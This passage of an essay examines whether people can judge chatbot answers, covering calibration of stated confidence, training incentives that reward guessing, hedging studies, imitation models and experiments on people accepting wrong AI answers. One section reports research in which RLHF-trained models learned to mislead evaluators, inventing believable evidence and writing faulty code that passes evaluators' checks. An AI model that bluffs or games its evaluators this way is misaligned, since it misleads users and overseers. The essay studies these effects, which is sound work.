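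| Source of the confidence | DeepSeek Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated with the answer | 0.956 | 0.937 |
| Stated afterwards | 0.920 | 0.959 |
| Agreement among repeated answers | 0.765 | 0.790 |

Asking the system how far to trust its answer worked surprisingly well, and much better than repeating the question. All three repeat answers matched the original on four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Claude's eight. This fits Ding's finding that a model can repeatedly give the same wrong answer.

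The models made so few errors that the exact figures mean little. Each of DeepSeek's nine errors carries a ninth of the weight in its AUROC, so moving one from the lowest confidence to the highest would lower the figure by 0.11. The questions were also short and factual, and the models got more than nine in ten right, so they may be worse at judging their own advice about a headache.

The wording of the request also affected the stated confidence. When Meyer and colleagues kept the answers fixed and asked for confidence in different but equivalent words, it changed by between 4 and 8 percentage points on average. Between 4% and 9% of answers crossed the 80% line, so a user who followed only answers above that line would have treated them differently because of the wording. The confidence that DeepSeek stated afterwards separated right answers from wrong ones well but was badly calibrated,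 averaging 78% when 91% of its answers were right.

Longer texts gave less encouraging results. DeepSeek wrote five claims about each of 20 people and gave a confidence for each claim. Its confidence averaged 92% for the claims that Wikipedia supported and 83% for those it contradicted. Wikipedia contradicted only five claims, so the second average is very uncertain, but few readers would take 83% as a warning.

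### Why training can reward guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a DeepSeek model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Kalai and colleagues explain such errors in two stages.

In the first stage of training, a model learns to continue text. It can't work out a person's birthday from their name, because no pattern connects the two. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage, even if the text contains no mistakes.

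Their proof compares producing statements with judging them. Take a mixture in which half the statements are true and half are random plausible falsehoods, and sort it by treating every statement to which the model gives a high enough probability as true. Then, approximately,

share of false statements the model produces ≥ 2 × share of statements sorted wrongly

If the sorting is no better than chance, half the statements are misclassified, and nearly everything the model produces on the subject is false. The approximation holds only if the model's probabilities fit its training text reasonably well and there are many more plausible falsehoods than truths, as there are for a person's birthday, where 364 dates are wrong.

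A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would avoid these errors, though it would imitate its training text very poorly. *The System Hallucination Scale* also describes a proof by Xu and colleagues (2024) that no language model can answer every possible input correctly. Even if that proof is sound, developers could still train a model to admit ignorance.

The second stage is later training, when developers could correct the habit of guessing but often have a reason not to. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess can then only help. Kalai and colleagues compare this to an exam on which students fill in every blank. If a wrong answer costs k points, an answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − k(1 − p). This is greater than zero, the score for "I don't know", only if

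p > k/(k + 1)

If the penalty for a wrong answer is 3, answering is worthwhile only above 75% confidence. The threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 90% for a penalty of 9. A user makes the same calculation when she decides whether to follow advice, where the penalty k is the loss from a wrong answer divided by the gain from a right one.

When OpenAI announced the paper, it published results for two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last two rows of the table show those results under the scoring rules.

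| | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| No answer | 1% | 52% |
| Points per 100 questions, no penalty | 24 | 22 |
| Points per 100 questions, penalty of 3 | −201 | −56 |

Without a penalty for errors, the model that guessed almost every time scores slightly higher, although it made nearly three times as many errors. With a penalty of 3, the more cautious model scores much higher, but either model would have done better by answering none of the questions. Nobody had told the models about such a penalty, so the comparison doesn't show how they would have behaved had they known.

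Kalai and colleagues want to change the scoring of the established tests, because developers compete on those and can ignore a specialised one. A later test, AA-Omniscience, deducts a point for every wrong answer. The company Artificial Analysis introduced it in November 2025, and only three models scored above zero at launch. Newer models may well do better, but a test alone doesn't show whether different scoring makes a model more honest about what it doesn't know.

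Mehul Damani and colleagues had tried changing the training itself earlier in 2025. They rewarded a model for correct answers and deducted the *Brier score*, the square of the difference between the stated confidence and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. If a model has a 70% chance of being right, its average deduction is 0.21 when it states 70%, 0.25 when it states 50%, and 0.30 when it states 100%. It therefore does best by stating the true probability. In their experiments, this training greatly improved calibration without reducing accuracy, even on kinds of question the model had not trained on, whereas rewarding only right answers often made calibration worse. The deduction is also smaller when stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Of the two calibrated systems above, the one that states 80% for every answer has an average deduction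 of 0.16, and the other has 0.07.

Changing how tests score answers would not remove every incentive to bluff. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that the people who rate answers for training often prefer confident, fluent ones to hedged ones, so a model can be rewarded more for inventing an answer than for admitting ignorance. A company that trained its model to admit ignorance more often might also lose customers to one that didn't.

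### How users read the signals

Even an accurate signal is useful only if people notice it and interpret it correctly. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, Mark Steyvers and colleagues showed participants a model's answers to multiple-choice and short factual questions, along with its explanations. Participants estimated how likely each answer was to be right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, which participants couldn't see.

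People who read the model's normal explanations overestimated its accuracy. The model's internal confidence also distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than people did, so useful information about its errors was left out of its explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra length did not improve accuracy, so a developer could increase trust in a chatbot just by making it wordier.

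Steyvers and colleagues then changed the explanations so that their wording reflected the model's internal confidence, with more doubtful language when confidence was low. People's estimates became more accurate, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is the best evidence for the view that the system should express its own confidence, because the participants learned nothing new about the subjects. They improved because the wording now included information that the model already had.

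The wording of a hedge seems to matter. In a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with help from an imaginary AI search engine. When its answers began with first-person phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that wasn't statistically significant. The first-person phrases reduced overreliance but didn't eliminate it.

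In the same year, Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues found that language models rarely expressed uncertainty unless asked to. When asked, the models were wrong in an average of 47% of the answers they marked as confident. People relied heavily on the models' answers even when these contained no expression of certainty, which suggests that they take a plain statement as a confident one. A model can therefore mislead people by not expressing uncertainty.

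Hedging helps users only if it is more common on wrong answers than on right ones. Suppose a chatbot is right 80% of the time and hedges on 60% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. Out of 100 answers, it hedges on 20, of which 8 are right, while 72 of the other 80 are right. A user who seeks a second opinion whenever she sees a hedge will catch most of the errors. If the chatbot instead hedged on 20% of its answers regardless of whether they were right, hedged and unhedged answers would both be right 80% of the time. She would seek just as many second opinions but catch no more errors than if she had chosen which answers to check at random. She would probably also learn to ignore the hedges, even if a later version used them well.

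Numbers are less vague than words, but Meyer and colleagues warn that people may trust a precise figure too much. Figures also do not ensure that people catch mistakes. In Cohen's puzzle experiment, students who saw a probability for each option still failed to recover from most of the AI system's errors.

### Whether a novice can judge the confidence

One objection is that a patient who can't judge a chatbot's diagnosis also can't judge the statement that it is 90% likely to be right. A quack can say "I'm 90% sure" as easily as a doctor can, and Socrates would presumably have said that only a doctor can tell which of them has good reason to be. If the patient asks the chatbot how sure it is of the 90%, she gets another number she can't judge.

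Schliesser describes a similar regress in attempts to supervise systems whose workings nobody can follow. People could build machines to check an AI system, but those machines would also be hard to understand and would need diagnostic tools of their own. He compares this to a government too large for its ruler to oversee. The ruler appoints officials to find out what is going on, and then needs somebody to monitor the officials. Schliesser concludes that skilled human judgment will become more valuable as AI systems produce more answers.

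The best reply is that other people can test stated confidence over many answers. One answer can't refute a confidence of 90%, since one in ten such answers should be wrong. But if testers collect 1,000 answers given with 90% confidence, a calibrated system should get between about 880 and 920 right. The testers need to know which answers were correct, but not how the system arrived at its confidence. A single user could hardly do this herself. If she checked 20 such answers, a system that was right only 75% of the time would still get 18 or more right in about one case in eleven, and so might seem to deserve its stated confidence.

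This kind of test has an advantage over publishing an accuracy figure for each type of question. To use published figures, the patient has to know whether her headache is the common or the rare kind. If the chatbot's confidence is calibrated for both kinds, it falls when her headache is the rare kind, and she only has to read the number.

Testers would have to check that the system is calibrated for both common and rare questions. Suppose it reports 90% confidence in its answers to 900 common questions and 100 rare ones, and gets 95% of the common ones and 45% of the rare ones right. That makes 855 and 45 right answers, or exactly 900 out of 1,000, so the system looks perfectly calibrated overall. But a patient with a rare condition who trusts the 90% will be wrong more often than right. She can't discover this from the number on her screen, but testers who know medicine can discover it and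 publish a warning, or the developer can correct the numbers.

The testers also need the right answers, and even answer keys for trivia can contain errors. The key that Meyer and colleagues used listed ten Grand Slam titles for the tennis player Jimmy Connors, so a model that correctly answered eight was marked wrong. When a model is confident in a right answer that is marked wrong, it appears overconfident. Meyer and colleagues rechecked the supposed errors and found several such cases, which raised DeepSeek's measured accuracy from 86% to 91%.

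Unsolved problems in mathematics have no known answers against which to check a system's confidence. Testers can measure how accurate that confidence is on solved problems, but it may be less accurate on unsolved ones, where Tao would most like to have it.

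## Does a convincing answer show that its source knows the subject?

Even when a chatbot reports no confidence figure, a user may conclude from a clear, detailed and well-organised answer that the source knows the subject. Defenders of the six answers disagree partly about whether this is a good inference. If sources that know a subject are much more convincing than sources that don't, a novice can learn a lot about a source's reliability just by reading its answer carefully; otherwise she needs results, tests or proofs.

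Suppose that a source knows a subject if it can answer new questions about it correctly. By Bayes' rule,

odds that the source knows, after a convincing answer = odds before × P(convincing | knows) / P(convincing | doesn't know)

A convincing answer is therefore evidence of knowledge only to the extent that sources that know the subject give convincing answers more often than sources that don't. The table shows the probability that a source knows the subject, given a convincing answer.

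| Sources that know and convince | Sources that don't know and convince | If half of all sources know | If 95% of all sources know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 90% | 99% |
| 90% | 60% | 60% | 97% |
| 90% | 90% | 50% | 95% |
| 60% | 90% | 40% | 93% |

In the last column the source almost certainly knows the subject, even in the bottom row, where a convincing answer makes this less likely. So if nearly all the convincing answers people get are right, that may be because most sources are good, and it doesn't show that sounding convincing is evidence that a source knows the subject.

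It also matters whom the answer convinces. An ignorant source usually finds it much harder to convince a doctor than a patient, so the doctor's approval is better evidence.

### Turing's game and Searle's room

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think, which he thought too vague to discuss, with a test of whether a machine can successfully imitate a person. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it after five minutes.

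An answer can pass for a person's and still be wrong. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, someone asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764 and, after about 30 seconds, receives the answer 105,621, which is 100 too low. Turing later remarks that a machine could make arithmetic mistakes on purpose, because its accuracy would otherwise reveal that it is a machine.

Turing's comparison of the imitation game to an oral examination is more relevant to novices. Examiners question students to find out whether they understand something or have only memorised it. Turing imagines an examiner asking a poet whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in a sonnet. The poet says it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", and the poet replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. Someone relying on memorised answers could hardly have prepared for these questions. But the examiner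 knows enough about poetry to judge the replies, while a patient who questions a chatbot about her headache may not know enough about medicine to recognise a bad answer.

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), John Searle argued that successful imitation doesn't show understanding. He imagined sitting in a room with a book of English rules for manipulating Chinese characters, though he couldn't read Chinese. People outside pass him questions in Chinese, and by following the rules he produces answers as good as a native speaker's. He still understands no Chinese, and he argued that a computer running a program is in the same position. Critics replied that Searle, the book and the room might together understand Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the book and still not understand a word of the language.

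Searle assumed that the answers from his Chinese room were good, so a patient could safely ask it about headaches whether or not anything in it understood them. She would be at risk from a room whose answers sound like a doctor's but are wrong, and Searle's example gives no evidence of how common such rooms are.

Recent papers continue the dispute. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues that when a model imitates a person's step-by-step thinking, the imitation is a kind of reasoning because it can produce new information. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) instead attributes a model's correct answers to its training on what people have written. It counts an output as a failure if any claim in it is one that a person would not have got from consulting reliable material. That seems too strict, since a correct new theorem might count as a failure. Both papers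 allow that a model can produce right answers by imitation, so calling an answer an imitation doesn't settle whether to rely on it.

### A sociologist among physicists

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans studied *interactional expertise*, their term for the ability to talk like an expert without being able to do the expert's work. Collins himself was their best example. He had spent decades with physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, which are tiny ripples in space and time, but he was not a physicist and could not have built a detector.

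In a test that the sociologist Harry Collins and colleagues published in 2006, a gravitational-wave physicist set seven questions, and Collins and a second gravitational-wave physicist answered them. Nine other physicists from the field then read both sets of answers and tried to identify the physicist. Seven couldn't tell, and two chose Collins.

This was a small test, with seven questions and nine judges, but it was much harder than impressing a novice. Collins had to satisfy people who could spot mistakes, and he could do so only because he had learned a great deal of physics by talking to physicists. His convincing answers were good evidence that he could answer more questions of the same kind, so someone who wanted an explanation of gravitational waves could safely have asked him. They were no evidence that he could do practical work such as aligning a mirror or repairing a detector.

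### What is missing from the written record

Language models also learn from what experts say, but mostly from what they write. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, argue that this leaves out much of what scientists know. In one of their examples, some early builders of a type of carbon dioxide laser followed the circuit diagram and put a heavy capacitor on the bench. Their lasers didn't work because the wire from the capacitor to the upper electrode was too long. Scientists who had spent time with a group that had a working laser would mount the capacitor upside down just above the electrode, and could do this without knowing why it mattered. A source that had only the diagram could have given a clear answer without mentioning that the wire had to be short.

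Another example is a paper by a physics professor that rejected the standard way of detecting gravitational waves. Collins sent it to several physicists, one of whom called it professionally done. The physicists ignored it anyway, for reasons such as never having heard of the journal or the author. They also recognised it as a familiar type of cranky attack on relativity. Collins and Thorne say that physicists learn to make such judgments largely by talking to one another, which language models can't do. They admit that a model might reach similar verdicts from written sources, because few respectable texts agree with the fringe.

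Collins and Thorne changed a well-known puzzle to test how language models handle something new. In the original, a game show has a car in one of three boxes and a goat in each of the others. A contestant chooses box A, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens box C to show a goat. The contestant should switch to box B, which has a two-thirds chance of containing the car. In the new version, the players are the few survivors of an apocalypse. All 20 models they tried in April 2025 recommended switching. Ten people who explained their answers all considered that a survivor might prefer the goat, in which case staying with box A is better.

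The contrast is striking but less clear than it looks. Collins and Thorne left out four of the 14 human replies, including a bare "yes" and a bare refusal to switch, but counted models that never mentioned the apocalypse. Two of the ten remaining people thought the unopened boxes were equally likely to hold the car. The question also didn't say what the contestant wanted, so the models' advice was right for anyone who still wanted a car.

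In a simpler case, someone told OpenAI's GPT-4o that a dead cat had been put in a box with a radioactive isotope, and asked how likely the cat was to be alive a day later. The model answered 50%, as if the question were the thought experiment about Schrödinger's cat. Collins and Thorne call such errors *overshadowing*, in which the huge amount of text about a standard problem causes the model to miss a small change in the question. Anyone can spot the mistake about the cat, but a patient who gets the standard answer to a medical question may not realize that one detail of her symptoms makes it wrong.

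Collins and Thorne conclude that models often seem to get cleverer because people have written down more solutions. They expect models to solve their new puzzle once others have discussed it. This makes their view hard to test, because a later success would fit it as well as the earlier failure did. A better test would use problems that nobody had solved. OpenAI's mathematical results of October 2026 count against the claim that models fail when a question is new, even though OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Collins and Thorne could reply that mathematics has fixed rules, and they already accept that machines may contribute to sciences where everyone agrees on the procedures.

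### Training that improves the impression

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) came close to deliberately producing the imitator Plato described. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, they trained small language models on ChatGPT's answers to a wide variety of questions. About 70 crowd workers then compared the small models' answers with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which. They rated roughly 70% of the small models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

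The imitation models had learned ChatGPT's style very well. The researchers used GPT-4 as a judge, and the share of answers it rated as authoritative in tone rose from 57% to 98%. When someone asked how one machine-learning method improves on another, both ChatGPT and an imitation model gave a short overview and a list of differences, but the imitation model's content was completely wrong. The table shows scores on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions on which ChatGPT scored 31.

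| Size of the small model | Before imitating ChatGPT | After imitating varied answers | After imitating answers to similar factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion adjustable numbers | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| 13 billion adjustable numbers | 20 | 15 | 27 |

The models sounded better but became less accurate after imitating a wide range of answers. Imitation and knowledge are not opposites, however, since the last column shows that the models became more accurate when the copied answers covered the kind of question in the test. The crowd workers judged overall quality on one set of questions, while the factual scores come from another. The experiment therefore shows that people rated inaccurate models highly, but not how often they accepted a particular false statement.

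Wen, Zhong and colleagues measured that directly in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) trains a model on people's ratings of answers. Because ratings are expensive, developers usually train a second program to predict them and use its predictions as the reward.

In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide whether the chosen answer was right. In the other, a model wrote a short program, and students with programming experience had ten minutes to examine it and run their own tests. The researchers compared each model before and after the training. The table gives the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted, counting only questions that the model got wrong both times.

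| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, predicted judgments on the same task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, predicted ratings of chatbot answers in general | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more of the models' answers overall after the training, although it had hardly made the models more accurate. When the models were trained with the first reward, evaluators made the wrong decision 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

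Training made the models' errors harder to detect. Before training, a model might begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other, which anyone could notice. Afterwards, it argued more consistently and invented more believable evidence. The programs that models wrote became harder to read, and faulty ones often passed every test the evaluators thought of. So the training removed some of the clues that help a novice, who relies on contradictions because she can't check the facts.

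Wen and colleagues used small models and strict time limits, and the reward for programming came from automatic tests chosen to resemble the evaluators' own checks. Their result therefore doesn't show how much commercial chatbots mislead people. The cause also seems avoidable. When the researchers rewarded models for being correct, the models got more answers right, and their wrong answers misled evaluators far less often. Developers can reward correctness in mathematics and programming, where they can check answers automatically, but this is much harder for advice about a headache.

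### Defining a thing and using it

A model can define a concept correctly and still fail to use it, so an examiner who distrusts style can't rely on asking for a definition instead. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers then asked it to recognise examples, produce new ones, and edit a text so that it became or stopped being an example. GPT-4o explained clearly that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme, but then completed such a poem with a word that didn't rhyme.

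"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" argues that a short examination can test whether people understand a concept because they misunderstand it in only a few ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few well-chosen questions can expose the mistake. Nobody with one of the usual misunderstandings will pass. If language models misunderstand things in other ways, they may pass the same examination and still fail at what it was supposed to predict. The paper calls this appearance of understanding *potemkin understanding*, after the fake villages that supposedly impressed Catherine the Great.

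Their main failure rates were 55% for recognising examples and 40% each for producing and editing them. Because guessing would give the right answer half the time, they doubled the error rate for recognising examples so that 100% would mean guessing. The models misclassified about 28% of the examples.

A critical post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, argues that this doubling inflates the numbers. It also halves the other two rates to 20%, but this appears to be a mistake, since the researchers had doubled only the first. Its better objection is that the study never measured how people do on the same tasks. Students often memorise definitions they can't apply, so a correct definition may be weaker evidence of understanding in people than the theory assumes. Mancoridis and colleagues had already argued, with examples, that some of the errors are ones no person who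 understood the concept would make. But without a human comparison, we can't tell how much larger the gap between defining and applying a concept is in models than in people.

The study also found that models' answers are sometimes inconsistent. Each model produced supposed examples of a concept and then, in separate conversations, classified them as examples or not. The classification conflicted with the model's earlier answer in about 11% of cases on average, but in 32% for GPT-4o and under 2% for o3-mini, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. Newer models may therefore produce far fewer contradictions. Having fewer contradictions would deprive novices of another clue, and would be an improvement only if the models were also right more often.

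Extensive knowledge can hide an error. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) describes a test in which models had to spot altered definitions of technical terms. In 78 cases, both reasoning models accepted a faulty definition that at least one simpler model rejected. The paper suggests that the reasoning models used their knowledge to fill in the missing part without detecting the omission. Some alterations were slight, however. One removed only the statement that a conversational interaction takes place between a user and a system, and many people would also have accepted that definition.

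### The same answers, rated by novices and experts

The most direct way to test whether novices can judge an answer's reliability by how it sounds is to have novices and experts rate the same answers, but few studies do exactly this. In an early study, *Credible Without Credit*, Peskoff and Stewart (2023) asked ten experts in fields from toxicology to ballroom dancing to write ten questions each and grade two chatbots' answers. The experts gave the 200 answers an average of 4.5 out of 5 for coherence. For accuracy, they put 111 answers in the top two categories and 38 in the bottom two. When asked about the Viennese waltz, one chatbot described a different dance.

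Peskoff and Stewart infer that a non-expert would struggle to tell good answers from bad ones because nearly all the answers read well, but they didn't ask any non-experts. They also found that the more coherent and concise answers tended to be more accurate, so style may have been some guide to accuracy. But the same experts gave all the ratings, and an expert who notices a false statement may also find the answer less coherent.

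A later study, *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026), included people who might use the advice. It examined four chatbots' answers for people whose abusers use technology against them, for example by tracking their phones. Participants rated their confidence in following each answer and how difficult it would be. Their ratings did not differ significantly between answers that experts considered perfect and those that experts found fault with. This fits the view that novices can't tell good answers from flawed ones. However, some flawed answers may have had only a small omission, and participants agreed so little with one another that a modest difference would have been hard to detect. They did rate one chatbot significantly lower than the others, so they weren't approving of every answer.

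Researchers often ask novices and experts to judge different things, which makes their judgments harder to compare. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five doctors and ten laypeople rated the same AI answers to 30 medical questions from an online forum. The doctors rated accuracy and possible harm, among other things, while the laypeople rated how trustworthy, understandable and easy to act on the answers were. A wrong answer can still be easy to understand, so a layperson who rates it highly for that hasn't made a mistake.

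Sounding good is sometimes part of what the user wants. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), participants rated AI answers above those of licensed therapists on every quality they were asked about, all of which concerned supportive communication. Someone who feels supported by an answer is a fair judge of whether it is supportive, but a worse judge of whether it will help them recover. The participants seem to have recognized this distinction, since they still strongly preferred help from a human therapist.

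Experts notice errors that careful reading would not reveal. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) reports that one expert caught an inconsistency because they knew that two states were mutually exclusive, which the AI system had failed to account for. The answer would have looked consistent to a reader who didn't know this. Questioning a source until it contradicts itself therefore works only when the novice can recognise the contradiction.

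### Research that its authors could judge

Even experts may find it hard to judge a paper outside their specialty, so scientific research is a severe test of whether an impressive product shows knowledge. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes a way around this difficulty. The researchers took the central questions of two good unpublished papers and gave them to AI agents, which are systems that can run programs and carry out long tasks by themselves. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The people who wrote the original papers, who knew the questions better than almost anyone, then graded the results.

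The agents did all the engineering without human help but could not make substantial progress on the research questions. A reader who saw that the programs ran might have assumed that the research had also succeeded. That would be a reasonable guess about a human team, because people who can build a complicated experiment have usually learned something about which experiments are worth doing.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders weren't neutral, because they had already chosen their own approach and might have undervalued a different one. Failing to answer an open question also doesn't make a source an imitator, since most researchers often fail at it. But the paper describes anonymous peer review as overworked and partly a matter of luck, so an AI-written paper that got through might have had good ideas or an inattentive reviewer.

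### Why much of what sounds right is right

These studies can make chatbots seem less knowledgeable than they are. Most of the models tested are old, and current ones get very high scores on many difficult tests. Some have solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve, with proofs that a computer could check, so a confident tone can't explain their success. Even in Peskoff and Stewart's early study, the experts mostly thought well of the chatbots, and seven of the ten would have recommended them for general questions about their own fields.

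Another argument is that imitation gets harder to separate from knowledge as the number of questions grows. A source that had to store an answer to every possible question would need an impossible amount of space. With a vocabulary of only 1,000 words, there are 10⁶⁰ strings of 20 words, far more than the number of atoms in the Earth. Most of these strings are nonsense, but the sensible ones are still too many to memorise. A model that answers many new questions correctly must therefore have learned something general about the subject. The usual method of multiplying two numbers, for example, takes far less space to store than a table of every product.

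This argument is sound, but it assumes that the answers are correct. A source can also satisfy novices on an unlimited range of questions by learning what novices generally find satisfying. Whether a model learns the subject or learns to satisfy novices depends partly on what is rewarded in training. Automatic checks on a program favour learning to program, although weak checks also favour learning to pass them with faulty programs. Ratings from people who can't judge the answers reward both knowledge and the appearance of knowledge, and the experiment by Wen and colleagues shows that the appearance can improve with almost no improvement in the knowledge.

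A novice's main reason to believe a convincing answer from a good chatbot is that the chatbot is usually right on such questions. The convincing tone adds little evidence that the answer is right, since Jones and colleagues found that AI assistants were only slightly more persuasive when arguing for the truth than for a falsehood.

### One style for every subject

In the table at the start of this section, a source either knows or doesn't know, but a chatbot may know one subject and imitate knowledge of another. People do this too, but a heart surgeon is usually less fluent about roofs than about hearts. She hesitates, uses vaguer words and may send you to a roofer. A listener can tell from these changes roughly where her knowledge ends, even if he knows nothing about either subject.

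Suppose a human adviser knows the answer to 80% of the questions people bring her and gets the rest wrong. She sounds sure of herself on 95% of the questions she knows and 30% of the others, so when she sounds sure, she is right about 93% of the time. Now suppose a chatbot knows the answer to 90% of the same questions but sounds sure on all of them. Its confident answers are right 90% of the time, which is less often than hers, even though it knows more.

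This also changes what a user can learn from testing a chatbot on a subject she knows. A tax lawyer might ask it twenty difficult tax questions, find the answers excellent, and then ask about her headache. If the medical answer is just as calm and orderly, she may feel that she is still dealing with the source she tested. Her test is some evidence that the chatbot is good at medicine, since a developer whose model is good at tax law has probably done well on medicine too. But the matching style is no further evidence, because the chatbot would have written the same way if it had been guessing.

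## Do people rely less on AI answers when the answers are wrong?

A chatbot that sounds equally sure of everything gives its users little help in spotting its errors. They might still spot some, for example when an answer conflicts with something they know. Researchers can test whether people rely less on wrong answers by giving them a mixture of right and wrong ones and counting how many of each they accept.

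### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested this with seven short puzzles, each of which has a wrong answer that comes to mind easily. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first experiment, 238 participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o, and 121 had no chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, chosen at random, with a short explanation each time.

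Participants consulted the chatbot on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones, so they relied only a little less on the wrong answers. If a source is right 80% of the time and people accept its answers at these rates, about 82% of the answers they accept will be right.

The table applies the same calculation to the later experiments by Shaw and Nave and to two studies from earlier sections.

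| Study | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that are right, if the source is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave, first experiment | 92.7% | 79.8% | 82% |
| Second experiment, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 81% |
| Second experiment, 30 seconds per puzzle | 67.4% | 72.3% | 79% |
| Third experiment, no pay for accuracy or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 81% |
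| Third experiment, pay for accuracy and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 86% |
| Jones and colleagues, when person and AI disagreed | 81% | 71% | 82% |
| Warren and colleagues, with source documents | 73% | 36% | 89% |

People were best at telling right answers from wrong ones when they had documents to read, or when they had money at stake and got feedback after each puzzle. The time limit did not reliably change how selectively they relied on the AI.

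Many people would have given the tempting wrong answer without the chatbot, so accepting it doesn't always mean that the chatbot misled them. In the first experiment, participants without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with one solved 31.5% of the puzzles it got wrong, including those where they didn't consult it. If the chatbot affected only the people who opened it, then for every 100 wrong answers they saw, they missed about 27 puzzles they would otherwise have solved. By the same reasoning, for every 100 right answers they saw, they solved about 46 puzzles they would otherwise have missed.

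Shaw and Nave call the pattern "cognitive surrender", meaning the adoption of an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. But acceptance rates don't measure how closely people scrutinized the answers, since someone who thinks hard and misses the error accepts the same answer as someone who didn't think at all. In the first experiment, people who did better on a short reasoning test followed fewer wrong answers, but in the second, with 485 people, reasoning scores didn't predict how often people followed the chatbot. In both experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow it.

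The third experiment, with 450 people, shows that some participants could have done better. One group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned after each puzzle whether they had solved it. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the other group. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. Everyone had to solve one puzzle without the chatbot, and 64.2% of the paid group got it right, compared with 42.4% of the other group. The paid group may therefore have caught more errors because they worked out more of the puzzles themselves. A patient can't work out a diagnosis this way, however much she wants to be right, so the experiment is better evidence of how effort affects people's judgments than of whether novices can detect errors.

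Having the chatbot also made people more confident. In the first experiment, people with the chatbot had an average confidence of 77.0%, compared with 65.3% for people without it, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. In the third experiment, participants were about as confident when the chatbot had been wrong as when it had been right.

### When nobody says "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether people still admit that they don't know an answer when an AI system offers one. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. The researchers chose details that online texts seldom mention so that the language model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, would answer incorrectly, and it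 almost always did.

In one experiment with 310 people, those without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 3%. Across the experiments, when no money was at stake, people without AI got 27.5% of the questions right and people with it got 9.2%. People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some answers that would have been correct. In the experiment that measured confidence, average confidence rose from about 30 to 76 on a scale of 0 to 100.

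These figures don't show how well people can tell right answers from wrong ones, because the AI system hardly ever gave participants a right answer. They also don't show how often chatbots mislead people about films. When Marcoccia and colleagues tried the questions on three leading models, including GPT-5.5, all three failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others. If participants had used one of those models, following its advice might well have raised their scores.

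Whether it is sensible to delegate to an AI system depends on what people have reason to expect from it. Someone whose usual chatbot answers questions about films correctly had a fair reason to expect a right answer in the study by Marcoccia and colleagues too. So the fact that the advice was usually wrong doesn't rule out sensible delegation, although the researchers argue that it does. They acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI system is usually right.

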